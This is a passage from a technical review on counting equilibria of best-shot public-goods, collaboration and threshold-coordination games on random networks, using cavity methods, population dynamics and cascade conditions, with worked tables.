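A simple way to solve them is to start with 1/3 for each probability, insert these values on the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. The values overshoot and settle slowly, with the error shrinking by only about 13% per step near the solution. Damping avoids this by moving only part of the way to the new values. Moving half of the way at each step reduces the error by about two thirds:

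| Step | p_c | p_s | p_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 1 | 0.4167 | 0.3542 | 0.2292 |
| 2 | 0.3904 | 0.4279 | 0.1817 |
| 4 | 0.3707 | 0.4460 | 0.1833 |
| 8 | 0.3724 | 0.4425 | 0.1851 |

To four decimal places, the values no longer change after step 8. They give

Z_player = 0.6276³ + 0.8149³ − 0.4425³ ≈ 0.7017,

Z_link = 0.4425² + 2 × 0.3724 × 0.6276 ≈ 0.6633.

The density of contributors is ρ = 0.6276³/0.7017 ≈ 0.352. It is slightly below p_c because a message leaves out one neighbour, who might have contributed and so removed the need for the player to do so. The entropy is

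s = ln 0.7017 − (3/2) ln 0.6633 ≈ 0.262.

A random regular network in which everyone has three neighbours therefore has about exp(0.262N) best-shot equilibria. For 100 players this is about 2 × 10^11, out of about 10^30 profiles. The single-number equation for independent sets gives r ≈ 0.318 and an entropy of 0.435, or about 8 × 10^18 independent sets for the same 100 players. About one in 35 million of these is maximal and hence an equilibrium.

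The messages also describe what players experience in a typical equilibrium. A free rider with m contributing neighbours has m neighbours in the contributing state and 3 − m who are served by others, which gives these shares:

| Situation of a player | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Contributes | 35.2% |
| Free rides with one contributing neighbour | 31.2% |
| Free rides with two contributing neighbours | 26.2% |
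| Free rides with three contributing neighbours | 7.4% |

The shares are consistent, since counting the links between contributors and free riders from either side gives the same total. Contributors have 3 × 0.352 ≈ 1.06 links per member of the population, all to free riders. Free riders have 0.312 + 2 × 0.262 + 3 × 0.074 ≈ 1.06 links to contributors per member of the population. Nearly half of the free riders depend on a single contributor.

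The entropy is less sensitive to errors than the messages are. Rounding the three probabilities to 0.37, 0.44 and 0.19 changes it only from 0.2617 to 0.2618. Small errors in the messages have no first-order effect on the entropy because, as *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices* notes, fixed points of belief propagation are stationary points of the Bethe free energy.

An average over the configuration model provides an independent check. One chooses the contributors, pairs all their half-links with half-links of non-contributors so that each non-contributor receives at least one, and pairs the remaining half-links with one another. Dividing the number of such pairings by the number of all pairings gives an average number of equilibria that grows as exp(0.2617N), with most of them at a density of 0.352. This matches the cavity result, as expected on a regular ensemble. Since this annealed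 average is an upper limit, the true entropy cannot exceed 0.2617, even if the assumptions of the cavity method fail.

### Networks with different degrees or thresholds

When players have different degrees or thresholds, the messages differ from link to link. One option is to run belief propagation on a particular network. To describe the ensemble directly, researchers use population dynamics, which represents the distribution of messages by a large collection of them. For a given tilt λ, the procedure is:

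1. Create a population of many thousands of messages with random values, each normalised so that its probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw an excess degree r, the number of other neighbours of the player at the end of a link, from the distribution q(r). If thresholds vary, also draw a threshold θ for this player.
3. Choose r messages at random from the population to represent those neighbours.
4. Insert them into the cavity equation to calculate a new message.
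5. Replace a randomly chosen member of the population with the new message.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the distribution of messages in the population settles.
7. Calculate the average of ln Z_player by repeatedly drawing a full degree k from P(k), a threshold if needed, and k messages. Calculate the average of ln Z_link from random pairs of messages, and the density ρ from the players' probabilities of taking action 1.

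The entropy then follows from

φ(λ) = (average of ln Z_player) − (z/2)(average of ln Z_link), s(ρ) = φ(λ) − λρ,

where z is the average degree, so that z/2 is the number of links per player. The procedure averages logarithms, so it estimates the typical count, not the annealed one.

In the best-shot game on an Erdős–Rényi network with an average degree of 4, for example, step 2 gives r = 0 in about 2% of draws. The new message then represents a player with no other neighbours, and at λ = 0 it has p_c = 1/2, p_s = 0 and p_n = 1/2.

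Dall'Asta and colleagues find good agreement between population dynamics and belief propagation on individual Erdős–Rényi networks of 10,000 players. The population settles even at densities where the messages on individual networks keep changing, so its convergence alone does not show that the result is correct. Ramezanpour and colleagues warn that the population's finite size may produce a positive entropy even when an infinite network has no equilibria.

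For coordination games with random thresholds, Dall'Asta also uses a faster method, which solves the equations on a single large random regular network for many draws of the thresholds and averages the results. The two methods give similar numbers as long as replica symmetry holds.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

On networks that are not trees, the cavity method requires short loops to be rare. Two networks from the earlier discussion of partial substitutes show the errors that short loops can cause. Both have six players with three neighbours each, so the K = 3 solution gives the same estimate for both, exp(6 × 0.2617) ≈ 4.8 equilibria. The network with two sides of three has only two best-shot equilibria, because if one player contributes, everyone else on its side must too. The network of two linked triangles has six, because each triangle has one contributor and the two contributors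 cannot be neighbours.

The error can be modest even on a small network. For K = 4, the equations give an entropy of 0.2475 and a density of 0.311, which predict 141 equilibria for a network of 20 players, with 6.2 contributors on average. The earlier 20-player network has 128 equilibria, with 6.1 contributors on average.

On a large random regular network, the typical length of a loop is about ln N/ln(K − 1), according to Mézard and Parisi. With a million players and K = 3, that is about 20 links. The branches around a removed player are nearly independent only if influence fades along such loops. In the K = 3 solution at λ = 0, each further link shrinks the effect of a small change in one message to about 44% of its size, on average. After 20 links, less than one ten-millionth of the change remains.

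The method also assumes replica symmetry. Ramezanpour and colleagues treat the equilibria as one connected group if any equilibrium can be reached from any other through a series of equilibria, where each step changes the actions of only a vanishing fraction of the players. If the equilibria form many distant groups, the actions of players far apart in the network can remain correlated because they depend on which group the equilibrium belongs to. A single set of messages then averages over groups that behave differently, and belief propagation may fail to converge or give the wrong count.

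Convergence does not guarantee a unique solution either. *Counting the Fixed Points of Binary Belief Propagation* (2026) notes that belief propagation may have several fixed points on a network with loops, and that the starting values determine which one it reaches. Repeating the calculation from different starting messages is therefore worthwhile, particularly in coordination games, where everyone playing 0 and everyone playing 1 can both be equilibria.

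## Public goods on random networks

Everyone has access to the good in every equilibrium of the best-shot game, so if a fraction ρ of the N players contribute, the total payoff is N(v − ρc). The equilibrium with the highest total payoff therefore has the fewest contributors, as Dall'Asta and colleagues point out. The entropy curve s(ρ) shows how many equilibria there are at each total cost Nρc.

### How many players contribute

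For K = 3, the cavity equations at λ = 0 gave the top of the entropy curve. Solving them at other tilts gives the rest:

| Tilt λ | Density of contributors ρ | Entropy s(ρ) | Equilibria with 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8.3 | 0.264 | 0 | Lower limit |
| −3.2 | 0.30 | 0.187 | About 10^81 |
| 0 | 0.352 | 0.262 | About 10^114 |
| 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.210 | About 10^91 |
| 4.1 | 0.44 | 0.088 | About 10^38 |
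| 5.3 | 0.458 | 0 | Upper limit |

There are 10^91 equilibria with 400 contributors, but they make up only about one in 10^22 of the total. About 95% of all equilibria have between 343 and 361 contributors. Outside the two limits the entropy is negative, so a large network almost surely has no equilibria there.

Dall'Asta and colleagues find curves of this shape for every degree they study. The table combines their limits for random regular networks with the top of each curve:

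| Degree K | Lowest density | Most common density | Highest density | Entropy at the most common density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.352 | 0.458 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.311 | 0.419 | 0.248 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.281 | 0.387 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.196 | 0.287 | 0.196 |

Each contributor serves at most itself and its K neighbours, so the density of contributors is at least 1/(K + 1). For K = 3 this minimum is 0.25, and the equilibria with the fewest contributors come close to it. For K = 10 the minimum is 0.091, but the lowest equilibrium density is 40% higher because contributors inevitably share many neighbours.

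For the lower limit at K = 3, Duckworth and Wormald prove in *Minimum Independent Dominating Sets of Random Cubic Graphs* that the smallest maximal independent set almost surely contains between 0.2641N and 0.2794N players. Their lower bound comes from averaging over the ensemble, which gives the same entropy as the cavity method on regular networks, and their upper bound comes from an algorithm that finds a set of that size. The true minimum is so at most 6% above the cavity estimate. The upper limit is less certain because belief propagation becomes unstable at densities above 0.425.

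On Erdős–Rényi networks with an average degree of 4, the density of contributors ranges from 0.244 to 0.504, which is narrower than the first-moment range of 0.216 to 0.564. With an average degree of 10, it ranges from 0.129 to 0.331. The upper limit of 1/2 for regular networks does not apply here because contributors may be players with few links.

These ranges determine how much a population can save by reaching a better equilibrium. For K = 3, the cost per player is 0.264c in the cheapest equilibria, 0.352c in a typical one and 0.458c in the most expensive, so a typical equilibrium costs a third more than the cheapest. For K = 10, every type of equilibrium is cheaper, but a typical one costs 54% more than the cheapest, and the most expensive costs more than twice as much. Extra links therefore reduce the cost per player but increase the proportion of it that a population could save by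 moving from a typical equilibrium to the cheapest.

Unequal degrees can widen the range further. Dall'Asta and colleagues list all the equilibria of a 20-player network with a few highly connected players and an average degree of 4. Its 48 equilibria have between 4 and 12 contributors, compared with 4 to 8 in the earlier regular network of the same size. The natural approach of choosing the best-connected players as contributors can miss the equilibria with the fewest contributors. In one of the two equilibria with four contributors, a player with ten links does not contribute, while two of the contributors have only three links each.

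Stability in Bramoullé and Kranton's sense is a stricter requirement, because every free rider must have at least two specialist neighbors. Dall'Asta and colleagues adapt the cavity equations to this condition and find that stable equilibria first appear on random regular networks at K = 5. Pin (2013), in *Public Goods in Networks: A Statistical Mechanics Approach*, concludes that players or algorithms can find nearly optimal equilibria fairly easily, but that stable ones are extremely hard to find.

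### Checking the entropy by simulation

Dall'Asta and colleagues also estimate the entropy without using messages or assuming that the network is locally tree-like. They define the energy E of a profile as the number of best-shot conditions it violates, which is the number of links between two contributors plus the number of players without access to the good. Equilibria are the profiles with zero energy.

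Give each profile the weight exp(−βE), and let Y(β) be the sum of these weights over all profiles. At β = 0 every profile has weight 1, so Y is 2^N. As β grows, profiles that violate any condition lose their weight, and Y approaches the number of equilibria. For two linked players, for example,

Y(β) = 2 + exp(−β) + exp(−2β),

which falls from 4, the number of profiles, to 2, the number of equilibria.

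The logarithm of Y falls at a rate equal to the average energy. Writing e(β) for the average energy per player, this gives

s = ln 2 − (integral of e(β) from β = 0 to infinity).

This method is called thermodynamic integration. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates e(β) by repeatedly picking a random player and proposing to switch its action. It accepts the switch if the energy falls, and otherwise with probability exp(−β × the increase in energy). Adding a penalty for departing from a chosen number of contributors lets us estimate the entropy at different densities.

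The researchers ran this procedure on networks of 1,000 players, using regular networks with K = 4 and Erdős–Rényi networks with z = 4, and averaged over at least 50 networks. The results match the cavity curves wherever belief propagation is valid. The simulation could not test the extreme densities, because it often fails to reach zero energy there and then gives only an upper bound on the entropy.

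### Small changes connect all equilibria

Each player has only one best response to the others' actions, so any two different equilibria differ in the actions of at least two players. But Dall'Asta and colleagues prove that a small rearrangement around one player is enough to move between equilibria.

Suppose first that a contributor stops contributing. Any neighbours who were not linked to another contributor now want to contribute. If two of them are linked, the second can free ride once the first starts. Each player who starts was relying entirely on the original contributor, so all its other neighbours are free riders and have no reason to change. The changes therefore spread no further than the original contributor's neighbours. If none of them needs to start, the original contributor resumes and the old equilibrium returns.

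Now suppose that a free rider starts contributing. It has at least one contributing neighbour, and all such neighbours stop. Some of their other neighbours may then have no contributing neighbour, so they start contributing. If two of these players are linked and neither has another contributing neighbour, only one of them starts. By the argument for the first case, the changes go no further, so they reach at most two links from the original free rider.

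The chain of five players shows both cases. Players 2 and 4 contribute at first. If player 2 stops, player 1 starts, but player 3 does not because player 4 still contributes, so the new contributors are players 1 and 4. If player 3 starts instead, players 2 and 4 stop. Players 1 and 5 then have no contributing neighbor and start, so the new contributors are players 1, 3 and 5.

On a network where everyone has K neighbours, a rearrangement involves at most K² + 1 players (10 for K = 3), regardless of the population size N. On a star, everyone else switches when the centre does, so rearrangements are small only if every player has far fewer neighbours than there are players in the network.

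A sequence of these rearrangements can turn any equilibrium into any other:

1. Find a player who contributes in the target equilibrium but not in the current one. There must be one if the two differ, because one maximal independent set cannot contain another.
2. Make this player start contributing, and let the others respond. All its neighbours are now free riders, as they are in the target.
3. Repeat with another such player until the target is reached.

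Every chosen player contributes in the target, so no two of them are neighbours. A player chosen earlier therefore keeps contributing when later ones are chosen, and its neighbours keep free riding because it provides the good for them. The number of rearrangements is thus at most the number of contributors in the target.

When degrees are bounded, the equilibria as a whole form one connected group, because each step changes only a vanishing fraction of a large population. The equilibria at one particular density may still not be connected. Each rearrangement can slightly change the number of contributors, and a path between two distant equilibria may need a number of rearrangements proportional to N. These changes could add up, so that every path between two equilibria with very few contributors passes through equilibria with more.

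A ring of six players, for example, has three equilibria with two contributors on opposite sides and two with three contributors at alternate positions. If players 1 and 4 contribute, every switch that leads to a different equilibrium leads to one with three contributors. For instance, if player 2 starts contributing, player 1 stops, and player 6 then has to start. Another switch can lead back to two contributors, such as 2 and 5. The three equilibria with two contributors are therefore connected only through those with three. Moving between them takes just one extra contributor on this ring, but on a large random network it might take a number proportional to N. The proof does not rule this out at very low or very high densities, where equilibria could form separate groups.

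Equilibria at less extreme densities show no sign of such isolation. For K = 3, Dall'Asta and colleagues use the cavity method to count equilibria at each distance from a given one, where distance is the fraction of players whose actions differ. A typical equilibrium has exponentially many others even at small distances. Equilibria with fewer contributors tend to be closer to other equilibria than those with more.

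### Repeated play and credible threats

The best-shot game rewards players for their own contributions. Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011), in *Collaboration in Social Networks*, study a game in which a contribution benefits only the contributor's neighbours. Each contributing neighbour is worth 1 to a player, and contributing costs X:

payoff = (number of contributing neighbours) − X if the player contributes.

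In a single round nobody contributes, because contributing only lowers a player's own payoff. When the same neighbours play repeatedly, each can base its contributions on what the others did before.

With two players, each can contribute until the other fails to, and then never again. If both do this, each receives 1 − X per round. A player who defects receives 1 once and nothing afterwards. If a payoff t rounds ahead counts δ^t times as much as one today, defecting is worth as much as receiving 1 − δ every round. Both players therefore keep contributing if δ is at least X, which is possible only if X is below 1. The analysis for networks assumes very patient players, with δ close to 1.

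In larger groups, a threat may not be credible. Suppose three players are all linked, X is below 1, and players 1 and 2 threaten to stop contributing if player 3 defects. If they carried out the threat, each would receive nothing, but if they kept contributing to each other, each would receive 1 − X. Player 3 can therefore ignore the threat and free ride. If X is between 1 and 2, the threat is credible, because a player with only one contributing neighbour would have a negative payoff from continuing.

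Threats must also be mutual. Suppose that player 1 punishes player 2, player 2 punishes player 3, and player 3 punishes player 1, with X again below 1. If player 3 defects, player 2 is supposed to stop contributing, but player 1 would then stop as well. Player 2 therefore does better by continuing to contribute.

These requirements determine how many partners, γ, each contributor must have, where partners are neighbours who each threaten to stop if the other does. Defecting saves X and loses γ contributions, so γ must be at least X. After one partner defects, a player must prefer to stop, so the remaining γ − 1 partners must be worth less than X. Together these conditions give

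X ≤ γ < X + 1,

so γ is X rounded up to a whole number. The contributors and their partnerships form a subgraph, meaning a part of the network, in which every player has exactly γ links. Every such subgraph supports an equilibrium, which Dall'Asta and colleagues call a collaborative equilibrium. The argument assumes that players ignore indirect effects of a defection, such as a chain of punishments that comes back to them through a loop.

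The cavity method can count these subgraphs. The message from i to j is a single probability w that i contributes and needs j as a partner. One number is enough because the conditions of two neighbouring players share only one unknown, whether the link between them is a partnership. On a random regular network,

w = exp(λ) B(γ − 1) / [B(0) + exp(λ) B(γ − 1) + exp(λ) B(γ)],

where B(n) is the probability that exactly n of i's other K − 1 neighbours need i as a partner, if each does so independently with probability w. The three terms in the denominator cover a player who does not contribute, one who still needs j and one who already has enough partners. For K = 4 and λ = 0, the solutions are:

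| Cost X | Partners γ | Contributors and their partnerships | Typical density of contributors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1 | Separate pairs | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 2 | Loops | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 3 | Groups in which everyone has three partners | 0.94 | 0.32 |

Each case has exponentially many equilibria. The entropy counts different partnerships among the same contributors as different equilibria. For γ = 1, *The cavity method for counting spanning subgraphs subject to local constraints* (2011) proves that the cavity count is correct on large locally tree-like networks.

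A typical equilibrium therefore has more contributors when the incentive to defect is greater, because each contributor needs more contributing partners to make defection unprofitable. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium at any cost, so this does not mean that raising the cost would make more people contribute.

Higher costs also make contribution more fragile. With γ = 1, a defection ends one partnership and affects one other player. With γ = 2, it can break up a loop, and the number of players in the shortest rearrangements that lead to another equilibrium grows only like ln N. With γ = 3, three partners stop contributing, then their other partners stop, and the collapse can spread through the whole network. The number of players who must change their actions to reach another equilibrium is then proportional to N.

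For the same reason, players cannot build up contribution gradually when γ = 3. Equilibria with γ = 1 or 2 exist at any density because pairs and loops can form one at a time. With γ = 3, Dall'Asta and colleagues find equilibria only when at least about 80% of players contribute. They compare this threshold to the "critical mass" that some sociologists consider necessary for collective action.

The existence of a critical mass is more certain than its size. Averaging over the configuration model shows that in almost every large network with K = 4, the only equilibrium of this kind with fewer than 39% of players contributing is the one in which nobody contributes. Between 39% and 80%, the average number of equilibria is exponentially large. Tilted counts are unreliable at these densities because any tilt that favours a density below about 89% gives even more weight to the equilibrium without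 contributors. The 80% figure may therefore be too high.

A critical mass also appears on Erdős–Rényi networks. In *Sudden emergence of q-regular subgraphs in random graphs*, Pretti and Weigt find that large subgraphs with three links per player first appear at an average degree of about 3.355 and immediately include about 24% of all players. By contrast, large collections of pairs exist at any positive average degree, and large collections of loops grow gradually once the average degree exceeds 1.

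In another version, the cost of contributing is proportional to a player's number of neighbours k, so X = xk. On Erdős–Rényi networks with z = 4, contribution becomes impossible when x is above about 0.79, unless everyone contributes at x = 1. For low x, typical equilibria have more contributors on denser networks, and well-connected players are more likely to contribute because they have more potential partners.

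Experimental evidence on whether network structure affects contributions is mixed. Dall'Asta and colleagues cite several experiments in which people contributed more in dense groups than on rings or lines. But in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people at a time play on five networks, ranging from separate, fully linked groups to a random regular network, and found that the network had no significant effect on average contributions.

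### A payoff from everyone's average action

People may also care about what the whole population does. A technology could be easier to repair if most people use it, for example, even if a neighbour's machine is enough for one's own needs. Ramezanpour and colleagues add such an effect to the best-shot game. Let a_i be +1 if player i contributes and −1 if it does not, and let m be the average of a_i over all players, which equals 2ρ − 1. Each player receives an additional payoff of

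h a_i m.

Players gain by acting like the majority if h is positive and like the minority if h is negative. Starting to contribute changes this payoff by about 2hm.

Suppose first that the best-shot action always earns a player one unit more than the other action. It then remains the best response as long as 2|hm| is below 1. Since m is between −1 and 1, all best-shot equilibria survive when h is between −1/2 and 1/2. At larger positive values of h, the equilibria with the fewest contributors disappear first, because they have the largest majority of free riders. On a random regular network with K = 3, the equilibria with the fewest contributors disappear at h ≈ 1.06, the typical ones at 1.69 and those with the most contributors at about 6. Two new equilibria appear just above h = 1/2, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does.

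Finding the equilibria is harder when these payoff differences vary between players. The average action links every player to every other, so the network of influences is no longer locally tree-like. An exact method for trees passes running totals of the actions along the links, but this is slow for large populations. The faster method treats the average as fixed:

1. Choose a density ρ and insert m = 2ρ − 1 into every player's payoff. Each best response now depends only on the neighbours' actions.
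2. Solve the cavity equations for this local game with a tilt λ.
3. Adjust λ until the density of contributors in the solution equals the chosen ρ.
4. Calculate the entropy at this density, and repeat for other densities.

Step 3 is essential because the local game also has equilibria at other densities. In those equilibria, players would respond to an average that differs from the true one.

Fixing the average ignores the effect of a player's own switch on it, which changes the payoff by 2h/N. This can matter even in a large population. The chance that this changes a given player's best response is of order 1/N, but there are N players, so the chance that it changes at least one player's best response does not vanish.

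Ramezanpour and colleagues apply this method to their best-shot game with random payoffs between 0 and 1, in which some players have only a weak reason to contribute. If h = 0.2 and 35% of players contribute, the global payoff favours free riding by 0.12. About 23% of players would then rather go without the good than contribute when no neighbour does.

This creates equilibria that the best-shot game does not have, in which some players follow their local incentives and others go against theirs to follow the majority. For positive h, exponentially many of these equilibria appear to exist with fewer than half of the players contributing, and the researchers conjecture that they persist as N grows. If contributors are in the majority but 2hm is below 1, almost every large network has no equilibrium, because some groups of three neighbouring players are in unavoidable conflict. In games with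 fully random payoffs, some pairs of players are in the same kind of conflict.

As h rises from zero, the entropy and the typical density of contributors fall gradually. On random regular networks with K = 3, they fall much faster near h = 0.43, where a group of equilibria dominated by the global payoff appears.

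## Coordination on random networks

Unlike best-shot players, who act when their neighbours do not, players in the threshold coordination game follow their neighbours. Player i takes action 1 when at least a fraction θ_i of i's neighbours do. Most research on this game studies whether action 1 can spread through a large network from a few players when everyone else starts at 0. This depends on the stability of one equilibrium, in which everyone plays 0, while the cavity method describes all the others.

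### The lowest and highest equilibria

Because actions are strategic complements, repeated best responses lead to the lowest equilibrium if all players start at 0 and to the highest if all start at 1. When all start at 0, a player who has switched to 1 never wants to switch back, because the number of its neighbours at 1 can only grow.

This process stops at the equilibrium with the fewest players at 1. The first player to switch has no neighbours at 1, so it plays 1 in every equilibrium. The next player switches because enough of its neighbours already play 1. Those neighbours play 1 in every equilibrium, so this player does too, and the same argument applies to everyone who switches later.

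Dall'Asta describes a method by the economist Federico Echenique that uses this idea to find every equilibrium. The method starts from the lowest equilibrium, forces a single player to play 1, and lets the others respond. If the forced player ends up with enough neighbours at 1 to keep playing 1 without being forced, the result is another equilibrium, and the procedure repeats from there. In the network of two triangles with θ = 1/2, forcing A to play 1 leads B and then C to play 1, but not D. The method is practical only when there are few equilibria.

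On a large random network, a simple message equation gives the density of the lowest equilibrium. Let h be the probability that the player at the far end of a link has switched to 1 while the player at the near end still plays 0. Let F(y) be the share of players whose threshold is at most y, and let b(m; n, h) be the binomial probability that m of n players have switched if each has done so independently with probability h. Then

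h = sum over k of Q(k) × [sum over m from 0 to k − 1 of b(m; k − 1, h) F(m/k)].

The far player has degree k with probability Q(k) = kP(k)/z. If m of its k − 1 other neighbours play 1, it switches if its threshold is at most m/k. The smallest solution h gives the density of the lowest equilibrium:

ρ = sum over k of P(k) × [sum over m from 0 to k of b(m; k, h) F(m/k)].

Each message needs only one number here, unlike in the count of all equilibria. The near player never switches back, so its decision depends only on what its neighbour does before the near player switches.

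### The cascade condition

If all thresholds are above 0, then h = 0 solves the equation, and everyone playing 0 is the lowest equilibrium. A small disturbance may still upset this equilibrium. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked when a single player who switches to 1 and stays there can set off a global cascade, one that reaches a positive fraction of an infinite network.

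Suppose h is very small. A player of degree k then has at most one other neighbour at 1, which happens with probability of about (k − 1)h. One neighbour is enough to make it switch if its threshold is at most 1/k. The right-hand side of the message equation is therefore approximately Rh, where

R = sum over k of P(k) × k(k − 1)/z × F(1/k).

R is the average number of further players who switch because one player did. A neighbour of degree k switches with probability F(1/k) and then influences k − 1 others. If R is below 1, each round of switching is smaller than the last on average and the cascade dies out. A global cascade is possible if

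R > 1.

Watts reached the same condition by looking at "vulnerable" players, who switch as soon as one neighbour does. When R is below 1, vulnerable players form only small connected groups. At R = 1 the average size of these groups diverges, and when R is above 1 one group contains a positive fraction of the population.

On an Erdős–Rényi network with a common threshold θ, the vulnerable players are those with degree at most 1/θ. If D is the largest whole number that does not exceed 1/θ, the formula simplifies to

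R = z × [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(D − 2)],

because k(k − 1)P(k) = z²P(k − 2) for a Poisson distribution. Suppose z = 5. With θ = 0.18, players with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, so R = 5 × 0.265 ≈ 1.33 and a cascade can spread. With θ = 0.22, only players with up to four neighbours are vulnerable, so R = 5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.62. One initial adopter then brings about 3.5 other players to action 1 on average, and the cascade stops.

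When R exceeds 1, a global cascade is possible but not certain. With z = 5 and θ = 0.18, about 37% of players belong to the large vulnerable group. A random initial adopter starts a global cascade if at least one of its neighbours belongs to this group, which happens with a probability of about 70%. The chance is 24% for an adopter with one neighbour and 93% for one with ten. A global cascade spreads beyond the vulnerable players, because others now have several neighbours at 1, and ends with about 99% of the population at 1.

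### Why more links first help and then hinder

More links give a player more people to influence, but they also make each player harder to influence, because one neighbour is a smaller fraction of the total. On Erdős–Rényi networks, the two effects give the following values of R:

| Average degree z | R for θ = 0.18 | R for θ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1.27 |
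| 4 | 1.73 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

For θ = 0.18, cascades are possible when z is between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below this range, almost every player is vulnerable, but the network is mostly small, separate pieces. Above it, the network is well connected, but most players have too many neighbours for a single neighbour to make them switch.

Watts found that cascades near the lower boundary come in all sizes, with the probability of a cascade of size n falling roughly as n^(−3/2). Near the upper boundary, almost all cascades are tiny, but the rare exceptions reach nearly everyone. In one set of 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 players, only one trial produced a global cascade, so an observer who saw only the other 999 would have thought such a network completely stable.

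Differences between players also affect R. At z = 5, R rises from 0.62 to about 1.07 if thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 0.22 and standard deviation 0.06 instead of all being 0.22. Watts found that more varied thresholds generally make cascades possible on more networks, while more varied degrees make them possible on fewer. A player with a low threshold may have many neighbours to influence, but a player who is vulnerable only because it has few neighbours cannot influence many others.

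### Contagion thresholds and pivotal players

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied the same game on infinite networks where each player has a limited number of neighbours and everyone has the same threshold θ. He defined a network's contagion threshold as the largest θ at which action 1 can spread from some finite group to the whole population. This threshold is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a square grid where each player has four neighbours, and 1/K on an infinite tree where each player has K neighbours.

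Morris proved that the contagion threshold never exceeds 1/2. If θ is above 1/2, each player who switches to 1 has more neighbours at 1 than at 0, so the switch reduces the number of links between players at 1 and players at 0. That number starts out finite and cannot fall below zero, so only finitely many players ever switch.

The contagion threshold can be close to 1/2 if the number of players within n steps of a given player grows more slowly than exponentially and the network is sufficiently uniform. Rapid growth, as in large random networks, hinders contagion because the action then reaches players who have few neighbours in common, so each of them has only one neighbour playing 1.

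Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, proved Watts's condition for the configuration model, assuming that the degrees do not vary too widely and that the network has a giant component, a connected part containing a positive fraction of all players. The contagion threshold is the value of θ at which R passes 1. Below it, the largest connected group of vulnerable players contains a positive fraction of the population, and any member of this group, which Lelarge calls a pivotal player, can start a global cascade. Above the threshold, a cascade started by a randomly chosen player almost surely reaches only a vanishing fraction of the population.

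On these random networks, the contagion threshold is at most 1/3, below Morris's general limit. If θ is above 1/3, only players with one or two neighbours are vulnerable. Each can pass the action on to at most one other player, and the spread stops at the first player with three or more neighbours. Random regular networks have a threshold of 1/K, so those with K = 3 reach this maximum of 1/3. On Erdős–Rényi networks the threshold is never above 1/4, because for θ between 1/4 and 1/3, R is at most 0.84 at any average degree.

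Watts's initial adopter stays at 1 even if that is not a best response. If it could switch back to 0, it might do so before its neighbours had switched to 1. Lelarge shows that starting with two neighbouring pivotal players solves this problem, since each needs only one neighbour at 1 and has the other. They convert all the pivotal players, and the process ends at what Lelarge calls the pivotal equilibrium. On Erdős–Rényi networks where cascades are possible, players at 0 and players at 1 can both form large connected groups in this equilibrium only when the average degree is close to the lower boundary for cascades. At higher average degrees, the remaining players at 0 form small, separate groups.

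When R is below 1, a large enough group of initial adopters can still start a global cascade. If a firm persuades a random fraction α of the population to adopt a product permanently, the probability h equals α plus (1 − α) times the right-hand side of the message equation. For z = 5 and θ = 0.22, the critical fraction is about 0.45%, or 45 people in a population of 10,000. With slightly fewer initial adopters, about 4% of the population end up adopting, and with slightly more, about 99% do. Lelarge explains the jump by the merging of small cascades. High-degree players stop each cascade separately but adopt when several reach them.

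### All the equilibria on regular networks

Morris describes equilibria in terms of cohesive groups. A group is p-cohesive if each member has at least a fraction p of its neighbours inside the group. Apart from ties, a profile is an equilibrium if and only if the players at 1 form a θ-cohesive group and the players at 0 form a (1 − θ)-cohesive group. Morris proves that equilibria in which both actions are played exist for every θ between the contagion threshold and 1 minus that threshold. The proof requires the number of players within n steps of any player to grow more slowly than exponentially in n, so it does not cover trees or large random networks. Dall'Asta's cavity calculations address random networks.

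On a random regular network with a common threshold of at most 1/K, only the two uniform equilibria exist. The network is almost surely connected when K is at least 3, so if both actions were present, some player choosing 0 would have a neighbour choosing 1. One such neighbour is enough to make that player switch.

For thresholds above 1/K, many more equilibria appear. In a network with K = 3 and θ = 0.4, a player needs at least two neighbours at 1 to play 1, and at least two at 0 to play 0. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every player takes the same action as at least two of their three neighbours.

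The cavity equations have a simple solution at λ = 0, in which a message gives probability 1/3 to each of the two cases where the linked players agree and 1/6 to each of the two cases where they differ. To check this 2 to 1 ratio, suppose player i plays 0. If j also plays 0, at most one of i's other two neighbours can play 1, which has weight (1/3)² + 2 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 2/9. If j plays 1, both of the others must play 0, which has half that weight, (1/3)² = 1/9.

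With these messages, the player term is 5/27 and the link term is 5/18, so the entropy is

s = ln(5/27) − (3/2) ln(5/18) ≈ 0.235.

A network of 100 players has about 2 × 10^10 equilibria, and in most of them about half the players take each action. In a typical equilibrium, 40% of players agree with all three neighbours and 60% with exactly two.

Solving the equations at other tilts gives the rest of the entropy curve. The table also shows the curve for K = 4 and θ = 0.35:

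| Density of players at 1 | Entropy for K = 3, θ = 0.4 | Entropy for K = 4, θ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.181 |
| 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.096 |
| 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.037 |
| 0.7 | 0.188 | No equilibria |
| 0.9 | 0.071 | No equilibria |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (all 1) |

For K = 3, Dall'Asta finds equilibria at every density ρ from 0 to 1. The smallest groups of players choosing 1 are loops, since each player on a loop has two neighbours on it. A loop is stable as long as no outsider has two neighbours on it. There are about 2^L/(2L) loops of length L, which explains why the entropy is close to ρ ln 2 at low densities. The two actions have the same requirements, so the entropy curve is symmetric, and loops of players choosing 0 can be stable when almost everyone else chooses 1.

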